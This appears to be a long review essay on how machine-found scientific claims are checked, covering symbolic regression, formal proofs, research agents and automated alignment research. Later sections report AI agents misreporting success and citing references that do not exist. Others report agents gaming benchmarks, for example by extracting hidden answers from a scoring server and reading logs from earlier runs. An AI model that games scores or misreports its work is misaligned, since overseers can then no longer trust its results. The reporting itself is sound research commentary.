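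∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)  and  ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)

and compares their ratio with dx/dy. But the first expression is always dx/dy times the second, whatever f is, so every formula gets a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this on some of the original data.

Since the program did find correct laws, they infer that it used a different criterion from the published one. Their best guess is that it looked for formulas in which, for a position x with velocity v and acceleration a,

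v(∂f/∂x) + a(∂f/∂v) = 0

Energy satisfies this condition because of Hamilton's equations, a standard statement of the laws of motion. With a minus sign instead of the plus, the condition can amount to Newton's second law. They think the search found physics because physics was already built into the criterion.

The objection is weaker for simple systems. For a single glider, the condition requires only that f stay constant over time, as any conserved quantity must. When there are several moving parts, applying the condition to one part at a time is stricter than requiring the total to stay constant. Energy meets this stricter condition, in suitable coordinates, because of Hamilton's equations. The journal *Science* rejected the comment. A bibliography entry for its first version, Hillar and Sommer's *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), points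 to a rebuttal by Schmidt.

The formulas are correct, so the dispute is about how much the program did alone. Schmidt and Lipson say that supplying velocities biases the search towards energy laws and supplying accelerations biases it towards equations of motion. Choosing which of these to supply gives the program a substantial hint from someone who knows physics. Yet the 2023 review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* repeats the claim that the program had no prior knowledge.

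### Gravity from planetary orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, were more open about their assumptions. They took 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and trained a neural network to predict each body's acceleration. The network had one adjustable number per body, which played the part of its mass. Symbolic regression then searched for a formula that imitated the part of the network that computed forces. It tried more than 100 million, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and length was

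F = G M₁M₂ / r²

which is Newton's law of gravitation, with r the distance between the two bodies.

The researchers had built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), his third law (forces between two bodies are equal and opposite) and the assumption that space is the same in every direction. They also chose coordinates and logarithmic scales that made the search easier. The program still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance, which is the central part of the law. In Khoo, Yang and colleagues' *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), another program recovered Kepler's ellipse from old tables of Mars's position, and these researchers also narrowed the search by hand in some experiments.

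On three further years of data, the formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's mass estimates were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network's force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. This is a good example of mechanistic follow-up because the formula search was not trying to match the masses. But it is a rediscovery, so the researchers knew when they had the right answer.

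### A new formula for weighing galaxy clusters

Astrophysicists estimate the mass of a galaxy cluster from the way its hot gas alters light left over from the Big Bang. The strength of this effect, Y, is proportional to the mass of the gas times its temperature. In theory, gas mass is proportional to the cluster's total mass M, and temperature is proportional to M^(2/3), so Y is proportional to M^(5/3). A cluster with 32 times the Y of another should therefore have 8 times the mass, although real clusters scatter around this rule.

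The Simons Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Discovers Secret Equation for ‘Weighing’ Galaxy Clusters* (2023) describes how Digvijay Wadekar and his colleagues looked for a better rule with symbolic regression. They found that the scatter in simulated clusters shrank if they replaced Y with

Y(1 − Ac)

where c measures how concentrated the gas is towards the centre and A is a fitted constant. According to UConn Today's *Astrophysicists Show How to ‘Weigh’ Galaxy Clusters with Artificial Intelligence*, they then worked backward from the formula to find a physical reason. Their explanation was that gas in the cores of clusters varies more than gas further out, so it helps to give the core less weight. If so, cores should cause scatter in other measurements too. *The origin of scatter in the X-ray luminosity* (2025) found this for the X-ray brightness of massive clusters, though only in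 one family of simulations.

*The SZ flux-mass (Y-M) relation at low halo masses* (Wadekar, Thiele and colleagues, 2022) reports that the formula gave no appreciable improvement for small clusters and groups of galaxies, which were outside its original range. Their gravity is weaker, so jets from black holes can blow gas out of them and lower Y. A second search found a different correction, Y(1 + M*/M_gas), where M* is the mass of the stars and M_gas the mass of the gas. Researchers can't experiment on a galaxy cluster, but they can make black holes or exploding stars more powerful in simulations. With the new correction, the relation between Y and mass stayed close to the theoretical one across many such changes. The team had used these simulations to find the correction, so this is weaker evidence than a test on simulations it had never used.

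The first formula was new, but correcting for concentration was an older idea. *The Impact of Cluster Structure and Dynamical State on Scatter* (2010) had already reduced the scatter in simulated clusters from 12.07% to 7.34% by correcting for how concentrated a cluster's mass is. It also mentions an earlier study that found the opposite correlation, possibly because the simulations treated gas differently. A formula found in a simulation may therefore describe the simulator's assumptions rather than real clusters.

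Liao and colleagues' formula for the density of matter has the same problem. They found it in one set of simulations, and its form worked in three others only after they adjusted some coefficients. They call the adjustment modest, but they could make it because they knew the true density in every simulation. An astronomer studying the real universe would have to know which simulation's coefficients to use, or already know the density.

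### Checking formulas against axioms

The AI-Descartes system automatically tests whether a formula follows from accepted theory. According to *ERBench* (2026), AI-Descartes first generates candidate formulas by symbolic regression, then uses a theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, to check whether each one follows from a list of axioms. If a formula doesn't, the system measures how far it is from one that does.

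Exact proof is a strict test for formulas fitted to data. The magnetic moment of a charge q moving in a circle of radius r at speed v is qvr/2, but AI-Descartes found 0.5022qvr, which no prover can derive from correct axioms because it is slightly wrong. The system can instead try to prove that kqvr is correct for some constant k. Such a proof supports the form of the formula but not its fitted number. In *AI Descartes* (2021), one of five formulas from physics textbooks passed the exact test, and the other four passed only when the prover could choose the constants.

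A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms, and it favours formulas that fit what scientists already believe. When Kepler published his laws of planetary motion, nobody could derive them, because Newton hadn't yet developed the theory they follow from. AI-Descartes would have had no way to tell them from a wrong formula that fitted the data equally well. A failed derivation counts heavily against a formula in a field with a complete theory, such as the motion of pendulums, and much less where theory is incomplete.

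### Recall and discovery in language models

Many newer systems use language models to propose formulas. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which the model writes a formula as a short program with blank coefficients, which other software then fits. The model's scientific knowledge narrows the search, but the answer may also have been in its training data. The standard test used to be 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, many of which a model can reproduce from memory when given the variable names.

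Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, built 239 problems to make reciting harder. For 111, they rearranged a known equation so that one of its inputs became the output. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, such as a chemical reaction whose rate includes kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. The best systems found the right form in 31.5% of the first group and 28.1% of the second, though the models they used are now long out of date. Recall may still have helped, since *A-SR* (2026) points out that a rearranged equation can keep recognisable pieces and that the problem descriptions give hints.

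*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores on 118 problems from current research. In one half, models look for a formula that fits real data better than published ones do. In the other half, the researchers alter a published formula, usually by adding a term, and build a simulator that follows the altered law. The models choose which measurements to take and try to work out the altered law.

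| Model | Fit to real data | Scientific validity | Recovery of altered law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

A fit score of 50 matches the best published formula. In the last column, a model scores 50 on a problem if it finds the published form and 100 if it finds the whole altered law. GPT-6 found the whole law in 42% of problems, the best result of the 14 models.

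To measure recall, Huang and colleagues gave all 14 models a description of each problem's variables, without any data, and asked for the best published formula. They then sorted the problems by whether all, some or none of the models could write it. The models recovered the published form 92% of the time on problems where all of them had recalled the formula, and 61% of the time where none had. But in both groups they recovered the whole altered law only 12 to 13% of the time. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all 14 models found the published form and none found the alteration. The simulated noise may make some alterations hard to detect.

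GPT-6 recovered the whole law in 39% of the problems whose formula no model could recite, almost the same as its overall rate. This is good evidence that it can infer new structure from data, though it fails more often than not.

Fit was a poor guide to scientific validity and to recovery of the altered law. When two models' formulas for the same real-data problem fitted unequally well, the better-fitting one was also the more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. One of the best-fitting formulas, for a problem in nuclear physics, contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. How well GPT-6 fitted the real data on a problem had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much of the altered law it recovered.

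### Is a readable formula better evidence?

Many physicists trust a short formula more than a neural network that makes the same predictions. Wadekar told UConn Today that in physics, "if something is giving good results, we want to know why". The argument for formulas has three premises: people can check a formula in ways they can't check a network, a short formula is less likely to fit the data by luck, and the laws of nature tend to be short.

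The first premise is right, because nobody can look at a network's thousands of weights and see whether the units match, or derive the weights from theory. But a formula that can be tested in these ways may still fail, and scientists can usually think of a physical explanation for a formula they already have. The explanation is much more convincing if it predicts something new, as the one based on cluster cores did.

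The second premise holds only for precise data and very short formulas. With ten symbols to choose from, there are 100,000 strings of five symbols and a million billion strings of fifteen. Most aren't valid formulas, but suppose they all were, and each wrong one had a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the data. On average, 0.1 wrong formulas of five symbols would fit, and a billion of fifteen. Searching over variables adds more chances for a wrong formula to fit, and *Ranking Prompt–Plateau Correlations in Gamma-Ray Bursts with Symbolic Regression* (2026) compared hundreds of combinations of variables. The look-elsewhere effect therefore applies to formulas as well as to bumps. A wrong formula can also fit for reasons other than luck. The student's second formula fitted because it is a good approximation to the truth over that range. *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) therefore warns that numerical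 checks can't certify the form of an unknown law.

The third premise is the weakest. Conservation of angular momentum was the simpler formula for the fast double pendulum, but it was only approximately true. A formula's length also depends on which functions are available to build it. The pendulum's law is short only if cosine is available, and Liao and colleagues added an S-shaped function because they considered it essential. Some laws of fundamental physics are very short, but that is little reason to expect a short law for the gas in a galaxy cluster, which depends on many processes at once.

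Some useful models may not reduce to a short formula. Nobody has a formula that turns a protein's sequence into its shape, yet AlphaFold's blind predictions give it stronger support than most formulas have. Formulas can also fail outside the range they were fitted to. *Symbolic Regression Is All You Need* (2025) found that published formulas for colliding neutron stars often did, although several formulas from symbolic regression did better.

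Scientists can also use an opaque model to judge a formula. Before looking for their second formula, Wadekar and colleagues trained a random forest, an opaque model made of many decision trees, to see how much a correction could improve the rule. If a formula does as well as the opaque model, it has probably captured most of the pattern that model found. If it does much worse, the data contain something the formula leaves out.

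## How the claims of AI research agents have been checked

The models described so far each produced one kind of output, such as a protein structure or a formula, and people decided what to do with it. A research agent, which is an AI system built on a language model, makes many of those decisions itself and carries out the research steps it chooses. Scientists now use such agents in mathematics, biology and AI alignment research.

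Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe how one of these agents works. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad question, such as why cooling protects a mouse's brain from injury. Kosmos then repeats a cycle:

1. It lists up to ten tasks, which are either analyses of the data or searches of the literature.
2. Copies of two simpler agents carry out the tasks in parallel by writing code or reading papers.
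3. Kosmos adds their results to a shared record and uses the record to choose the next tasks.

The agent runs for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

An AI research agent's report is much harder to check than a single prediction. AlphaFold performs the same task for every protein, so its record on a hundred CASP targets is a fair guide to how it will do on similar ones. An agent's report depends on a long series of choices made for that project alone, such as which data to exclude and which result to pursue. Many of the agent's attempts produce nothing useful and never appear in the report. The claims are also in prose, so before experts can judge a claim that one process "may drive" another, they have to decide what would make it true.

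### Checks from strongest to weakest

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank checks by whether passing guarantees that a claim is true and by how hard it is to pass with a false one. Their ranking has eight levels, including these five:

| Check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | The formal statement may differ from the claim people care about |
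| Executable test | A Hadamard matrix of order 668, August 2026 | The test may cover only part of the claim |
| Physical experiment | Co-Scientist's drugs for liver fibrosis | Someone has to interpret the measurements |
| Expert judgement | The First Proof contests | Experts are scarce and can miss errors |
| A model's own opinion | An agent that reported eight successes out of eight | The model may share the errors it is looking for |

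The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof that he found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel can check every step of a proof. The proof is about 17 million lines long, more than any referee could read.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein,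 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run this check, which doesn't weaken the result, because Lean's kernel gives the same result whoever runs it and anyone can rerun the scripts.

Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have a full explanation they can read. Rubinstein's guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

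A formal proof can fail to support the claim people attach to it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the equations of fluid flow, with about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a dispute over whether its formal statement accurately expressed the informal one. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. One of Paul Erdős's problems that AI solved in January 2026 turned out to have appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that for another, number 728, a volunteer who had often found earlier solutions to such problems searched the literature and found none.

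Checking a Hadamard matrix is a good example of an executable test. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. 668 was the smallest size at which mathematicians suspected one existed but hadn't found it, until Alpöge and two colleagues found one in August 2026 with Claude's help. A short program can confirm the result by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, without any information about how Claude helped. This test covers the whole claim, so it's as good as a proof, whereas software tests usually cover only some of the cases a program might meet.

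Claims about nature generally need to be checked by physical experiment. Co-Scientist and Robin, for example, proposed drugs that were then tested in the laboratory. The A-Lab dispute showed how much can depend on how the result of an experiment is interpreted.

The model's own opinion is at the bottom of the ranking. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks and the auditor could verify none of them. Asking a second model to review the first helps less than it seems to, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes and to give higher marks to text that resembles their own.

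Models can still be useful critics. In one case Liu describes, several leading models reviewed a number theory paper over 12 rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify, a program that has one agent suggest possible errors and another check them, then found an error. It also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, which OpenAI's own model had overlooked. Liu helped develop OSVerify, so these cases may be among its best. But a model's objection is more useful than its approval, because it points a mathematician to a particular line to check.

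### First Proof

Many AI systems write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so experts have to read them. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own research to test how good such proofs are. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain that they had solved every problem but had never published or presented the answers. They posted the answers encrypted and released the key about a week later. Most of the problems were lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger one, and had proofs of about five pages.

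Aletheia, an agent from Google DeepMind, did best. A majority of the experts who assessed its work accepted all six solutions it released, while an OpenAI model got about five right. *RMA* (2026) notes that Aletheia released no solution for the other four problems. Six good proofs alone are arguably more useful to a mathematician than the same six mixed with four bad ones.

The answers were sealed, as in CASP, but the organisers didn't grade the results, and participants ran their own systems, so nobody could confirm that the systems had worked without human help. The organisers had also tried many of the questions beforehand on Google's and OpenAI's chatbots. Both companies keep such conversations for days or weeks, so they briefly held those questions, though not the mathematicians' answers.

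In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter contest with new problems. They ran every system themselves, gave each one 24 hours, and hid the systems' identities from the referees. A third batch followed in October.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Marking | Informal | Two or three referees per solution | Two or three referees per solution |
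| Problems solved, out of ten | Aletheia 6, OpenAI about 5 | ProofCouncil 6; at least one of four systems solved 7 | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, MerLean 4, Siege 3, Humanize 0 |

The columns don't measure progress directly, because the problems and the marking changed, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. ProofCouncil is a program that calls publicly available models many times. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), it cost about $350 per problem in June, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, which solved four problems, cost $12.

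The June referees noticed that the systems often proved routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, or cited papers that didn't contain the result they needed. These errors take a long time to find because most of the proof is right. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question, and several solutions borrowed its wording and labels without citing it. On another problem, one system found a new approach that impressed the referees.

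In October, referees scored submissions from −1 to 1, and a system scored zero if it submitted nothing. A bad proof, which takes up a referee's time, could therefore score lower than no proof at all. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege declined five of the ten problems. Three of its five submissions passed.

Expert marking is also hard to scale up. In June the organisers recruited 30 mathematicians to mark 39 solutions. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, about half of them unverified. At June's ratio of mathematicians to solutions, marking all 722 would take about 550 mathematicians. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts for a sign error and revised fourteen.

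### A hypothesis that a laboratory had kept to itself

The best-known test of an agent in biology compared its explanations with an unpublished finding. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, Penadés described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. According to Google DeepMind, it returned five possible explanations within two days, ranked by priority. The first matched the team's own finding that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, and it had not.

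This was close to a blind prediction, because the answer was unpublished and Penadés, not Google, judged the match. But earlier papers had revealed part of the answer. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that Penadés's team had published a paper in 2023 about how these genetic elements take tails from viruses, and that Co-Scientist had this paper to work from. In 2023 the team thought the elements could only use tails from viruses infecting the same cell. It later found that they could also pick up tails from outside the cell.

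The dispute is therefore about how much Co-Scientist added to what was already published. It did not work out the whole mechanism from scratch, and the 2023 paper already contained the main ingredient. Still, the researchers who wrote that paper had not yet seen the full answer, so a system that ranks the right next step first could have saved them time. A fair comparison would have given the same papers to a few microbiologists from other laboratories and asked for their five best guesses.

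One match also isn't enough to estimate a success rate. That would require asking Co-Scientist about many unpublished results and counting both the matches and the misses.

### Marking 102 statements from Kosmos

Kosmos's developers extracted 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted, using their own analysis or reading. The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they couldn't just confirm that its reasoning looked plausible. They marked 79.4% of the statements as supported.

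| Type of statement | Supported | Counts that fit the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Kosmos was least accurate at interpretation, which is usually where discoveries are made. The developers think it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. Only 19 interpretive statements were checked, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 34% to 80%. The true rate could be almost as good as for the other types of statement, or much worse. The developers chose the three reports themselves and call them representative.

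Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five of them would be wrong on average, and the report doesn't show which ones. If errors were independent, only about 0.3% of discoveries would contain none. Many errors won't affect the conclusion, but it takes an expert to tell which ones do.

Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries, three of which reproduced other scientists' findings that Kosmos hadn't seen during the run. In the mouse-brain study, Kosmos's measurements of 15 chemicals agreed almost perfectly with the original team's. Because Kosmos analysed the same data, this shows that it did the analysis competently, but a flaw in the experiment would have affected both results. For another discovery, about Alzheimer's disease, the researchers preferred the results from an early stage of the run, rewrote the titles and summaries by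 hand, and had a final report generated from those. This is weaker evidence of what the agent can do alone, though it may be a sensible way to use one.

### Invented worlds

With real data, it's hard to tell whether an agent has discovered something or remembered it. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, June 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents in five simulated worlds with invented rules. Four simulate chemistry, ecology, genetics and physics, and the fifth is made of causal relationships. Each world has about five rules that would be completely atypical on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, keep the rules secret so that future models can't train on them.

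The agent, Albert, has three to six simulated instruments in each world. One part of Albert makes the first observations, a second proposes hypotheses, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. They continue until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Other models then count how many rules the theory got right, and people have checked many of those counts.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule in the causal world but only two in chemistry. In each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found at most three of the five rules with either model. Both models did better than earlier ones, though newer models have since replaced them. Since no textbook contains these rules, the results are good evidence that language models can work out unfamiliar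 laws by experiment, at least in small, tidy worlds.

The scores are generous, though, because Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times per world and counted only the best run. A model that found every rule in 40% of its runs would appear to do so 78% of the time. They also didn't subtract points for false rules, so a theory with three right rules and two invented ones scored the same as one with just the three right rules. In the terms used for particle searches, they measured the agent's power but not its false alarms. They could measure false alarms by adding a world in which some of the instruments' readings are pure noise and checking whether Albert reports a rule for them.

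The test also revealed a new kind of leakage. In early runs, some agents found logs of previous attempts on the computer and tried to read the results there instead of doing experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence, but it meant the runs were no longer independent. They now isolate each run from the others.

### Many runs and one published result

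Reporting the best of three runs is a mild form of selective reporting, which means publishing the results that look good and leaving out the rest. Selective reporting is an old problem in science, but agents make it much easier.

Suppose a laboratory has data on two unrelated quantities. It runs an agent on the data 60 times, and each time the agent makes slightly different but reasonable choices about which people to include and what to adjust for. Each run has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" link, so on average three will. The laboratory publishes the most convincing result, which has a p-value of 0.01.

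Everything in the paper may be accurate, and anyone who reruns the code will get the same number. But if the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of them would reach 0.01 is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45%

This is the look-elsewhere effect again. The real chance would be lower because runs on the same data overlap, but readers can't estimate it unless they know that there were 60 runs. On new data, the published link would have only a 5% chance of being significant again.

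This can also happen within a single run without anyone intending it. A Kosmos run includes 166 data analyses on average. If each tested one effect that didn't exist, about eight would come out significant.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, showed how easily an agent can find the result it is asked for. They gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded.

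| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The two agents' estimates conflict less than their conclusions, which Fa and Culjak call conflicting. Fa and Culjak report the second result per 1 nmol/L. Converted to the units of the first, its interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small link, so its failure to find one isn't evidence that there is none. A reader of both analyses would conclude that any link is tiny, but a reader of only one could accept that agent's conclusion.

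One proposal is that scientists treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. Another is that agents also try to refute their own results. This takes little extra work and seems clearly worthwhile, but more analysis of the same data can't remove a bias in how the data were collected.

Failed attempts matter much less in formal mathematics. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems, but the failures don't weaken any proof that Lean accepts. The number of attempts does matter when people or models judge the proofs, because selecting the most convincing of thousands of attempts will also select some convincing mistakes. *Bolzano* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for one system, which tried 420 open problems from papers at a computer science conference. Of the results, 41 looked promising. The developers report four problems as solved,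 after checking the results carefully and getting confirmation from the original papers' authors.

### What developers release

Readers can allow for selection only if developers disclose it. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems and recorded what each system's developers had made public.

| Released or reported | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| How they selected the results they reported | 16 (67%) |
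| Random seeds or records of the run | 9 (38%) |
| Any check that the results were new | 9 (38%) |

An agent's code alone is often not enough to reproduce a result, because the agent may take different steps on a second run. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs of the agent Kosmos may not reach the same discoveries. Someone checking a result may therefore also need the seeds, which are the starting values for the program's random choices, and a trace, which records what the agent did at each step.

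The figures are approximate. Ding and colleagues had a second person repeat some of the work on ten systems, using only the abstracts. The two sets of results agreed 90% of the time on what developers had released, but only 60% of the time on novelty checks and on selection. Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs.

Nine of the 24 systems use their results to decide what to do next. Only one of them, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, based that decision on a physical measurement, and it predates agents built on language models. Most of the others relied on an internal score or an automated reviewer, so they could have improved the score without making their findings more accurate.

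Some checks need neither an expert nor a laboratory. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* describes an audit of 15 papers from each of five research systems. For one system, the auditors could confirm the reported scores in only 42% of papers, and up to 21% of a system's references didn't exist. ScientistOne was the only system with no invented references, but the auditors had built it themselves with these checks in mind. A paper can pass these checks and still reach the wrong conclusion, but a program can run them on every paper before a scientist reads it.

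## Agents doing alignment research: experiments with and without a score

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and to find out whether they do. Some of this work is easy to score. If researchers train a model to lie less, they can count its false statements on a set of test questions before and after training. But AI companies also need to know whether their next, more capable model will be safe when people use it, and no set of test questions can settle that in advance.

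Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a spectrum from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, have no clear criteria, so competent experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though it is hard to write down a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because agents trained to win human approval could then make errors that reviewers don't notice.

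Fuzzy tasks are common in alignment research because the most direct test, giving an advanced system the chance to do serious harm, is too dangerous. Researchers instead measure something safer, such as honesty on a benchmark, and must judge how much they can infer from it about the behaviour they care about. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which agents worked on alignment problems that had a score, and a study of whether models can judge research proposals, which have no score.

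### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train AI systems that are better than they are at the task in question. Research on weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation with two models, a small one in place of the people and a larger one in place of the advanced system:

1. Researchers train the small model on correct answers, which makes it a mediocre teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples and gets many of them wrong.
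3. The large model, the student, learns from those labels.
4. For comparison, researchers train another copy of the large model on correct labels.

If w is the teacher's accuracy, s the student's, and c the accuracy of the copy that had correct labels, then

performance gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as a copy of itself trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the copy 80%, a student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 0.23 of the gap between them, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has recovered 0.97.

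Those were the best human and agent scores in the first experiment, published in April 2026. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Each agent came up with methods, trained models in its own workspace and shared its findings with the others. It could send predictions to a server, which returned a score but not the correct answers. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, and their work cost about $18,000.

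This comparison group is weak. The agents started with the researchers' code and worked for a total of 800 hours. They could also invent methods, while the researchers had only tuned existing ones. The researchers also gave the agents some help by assigning each a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than 0.7 of the gap. The experiment shows that agents can improve a lot on published methods for this problem at modest cost, but not how they would compare with people who had the same time and freedom.

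The 0.97 also isn't a proper held-out result, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and keep whatever raised the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. The tests allowed changes to a method's settings but not to the method itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code.

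The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models, so the top method may still be untested at that scale. The researchers suspect that they extracted the large model's preferences too crudely for the method to work. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

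### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also learned to tell which model had written each solution, and which models were more often right.
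- Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next round.
- Some extracted the correct answers from the server. An agent would change one prediction, leave the rest alone, and see whether the score rose.

The last of these is leakage, which happened even though the researchers had removed every label from the agents' workspaces. With 1,000 test examples, changing one prediction moves the accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. If the server reports scores that precisely, an agent can change one prediction and learn the right answer from whether the score rises or falls. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

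The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the usual safeguard against shortcuts had failed. Each task had a second, held-out test set of a different kind, such as competition problems for maths, which can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. The methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data did well on the second sets too, presumably because the most common answer was still a good guess.

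The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to a replication, a standard check in the natural sciences. But the same team ran it, and it covered only one method.

### Training models out of ten failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a problem closer to everyday alignment work. The agents had to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. For each, three to five benchmarks measured how often the model behaved well. If training raises a benchmark from its starting value to a new score, where 1 is perfect, the share of the gap closed is

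(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

so going from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. For shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 that is the cube root of 0.08, or 0.43. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't do well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
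|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how a task is scored | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own earlier answers when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
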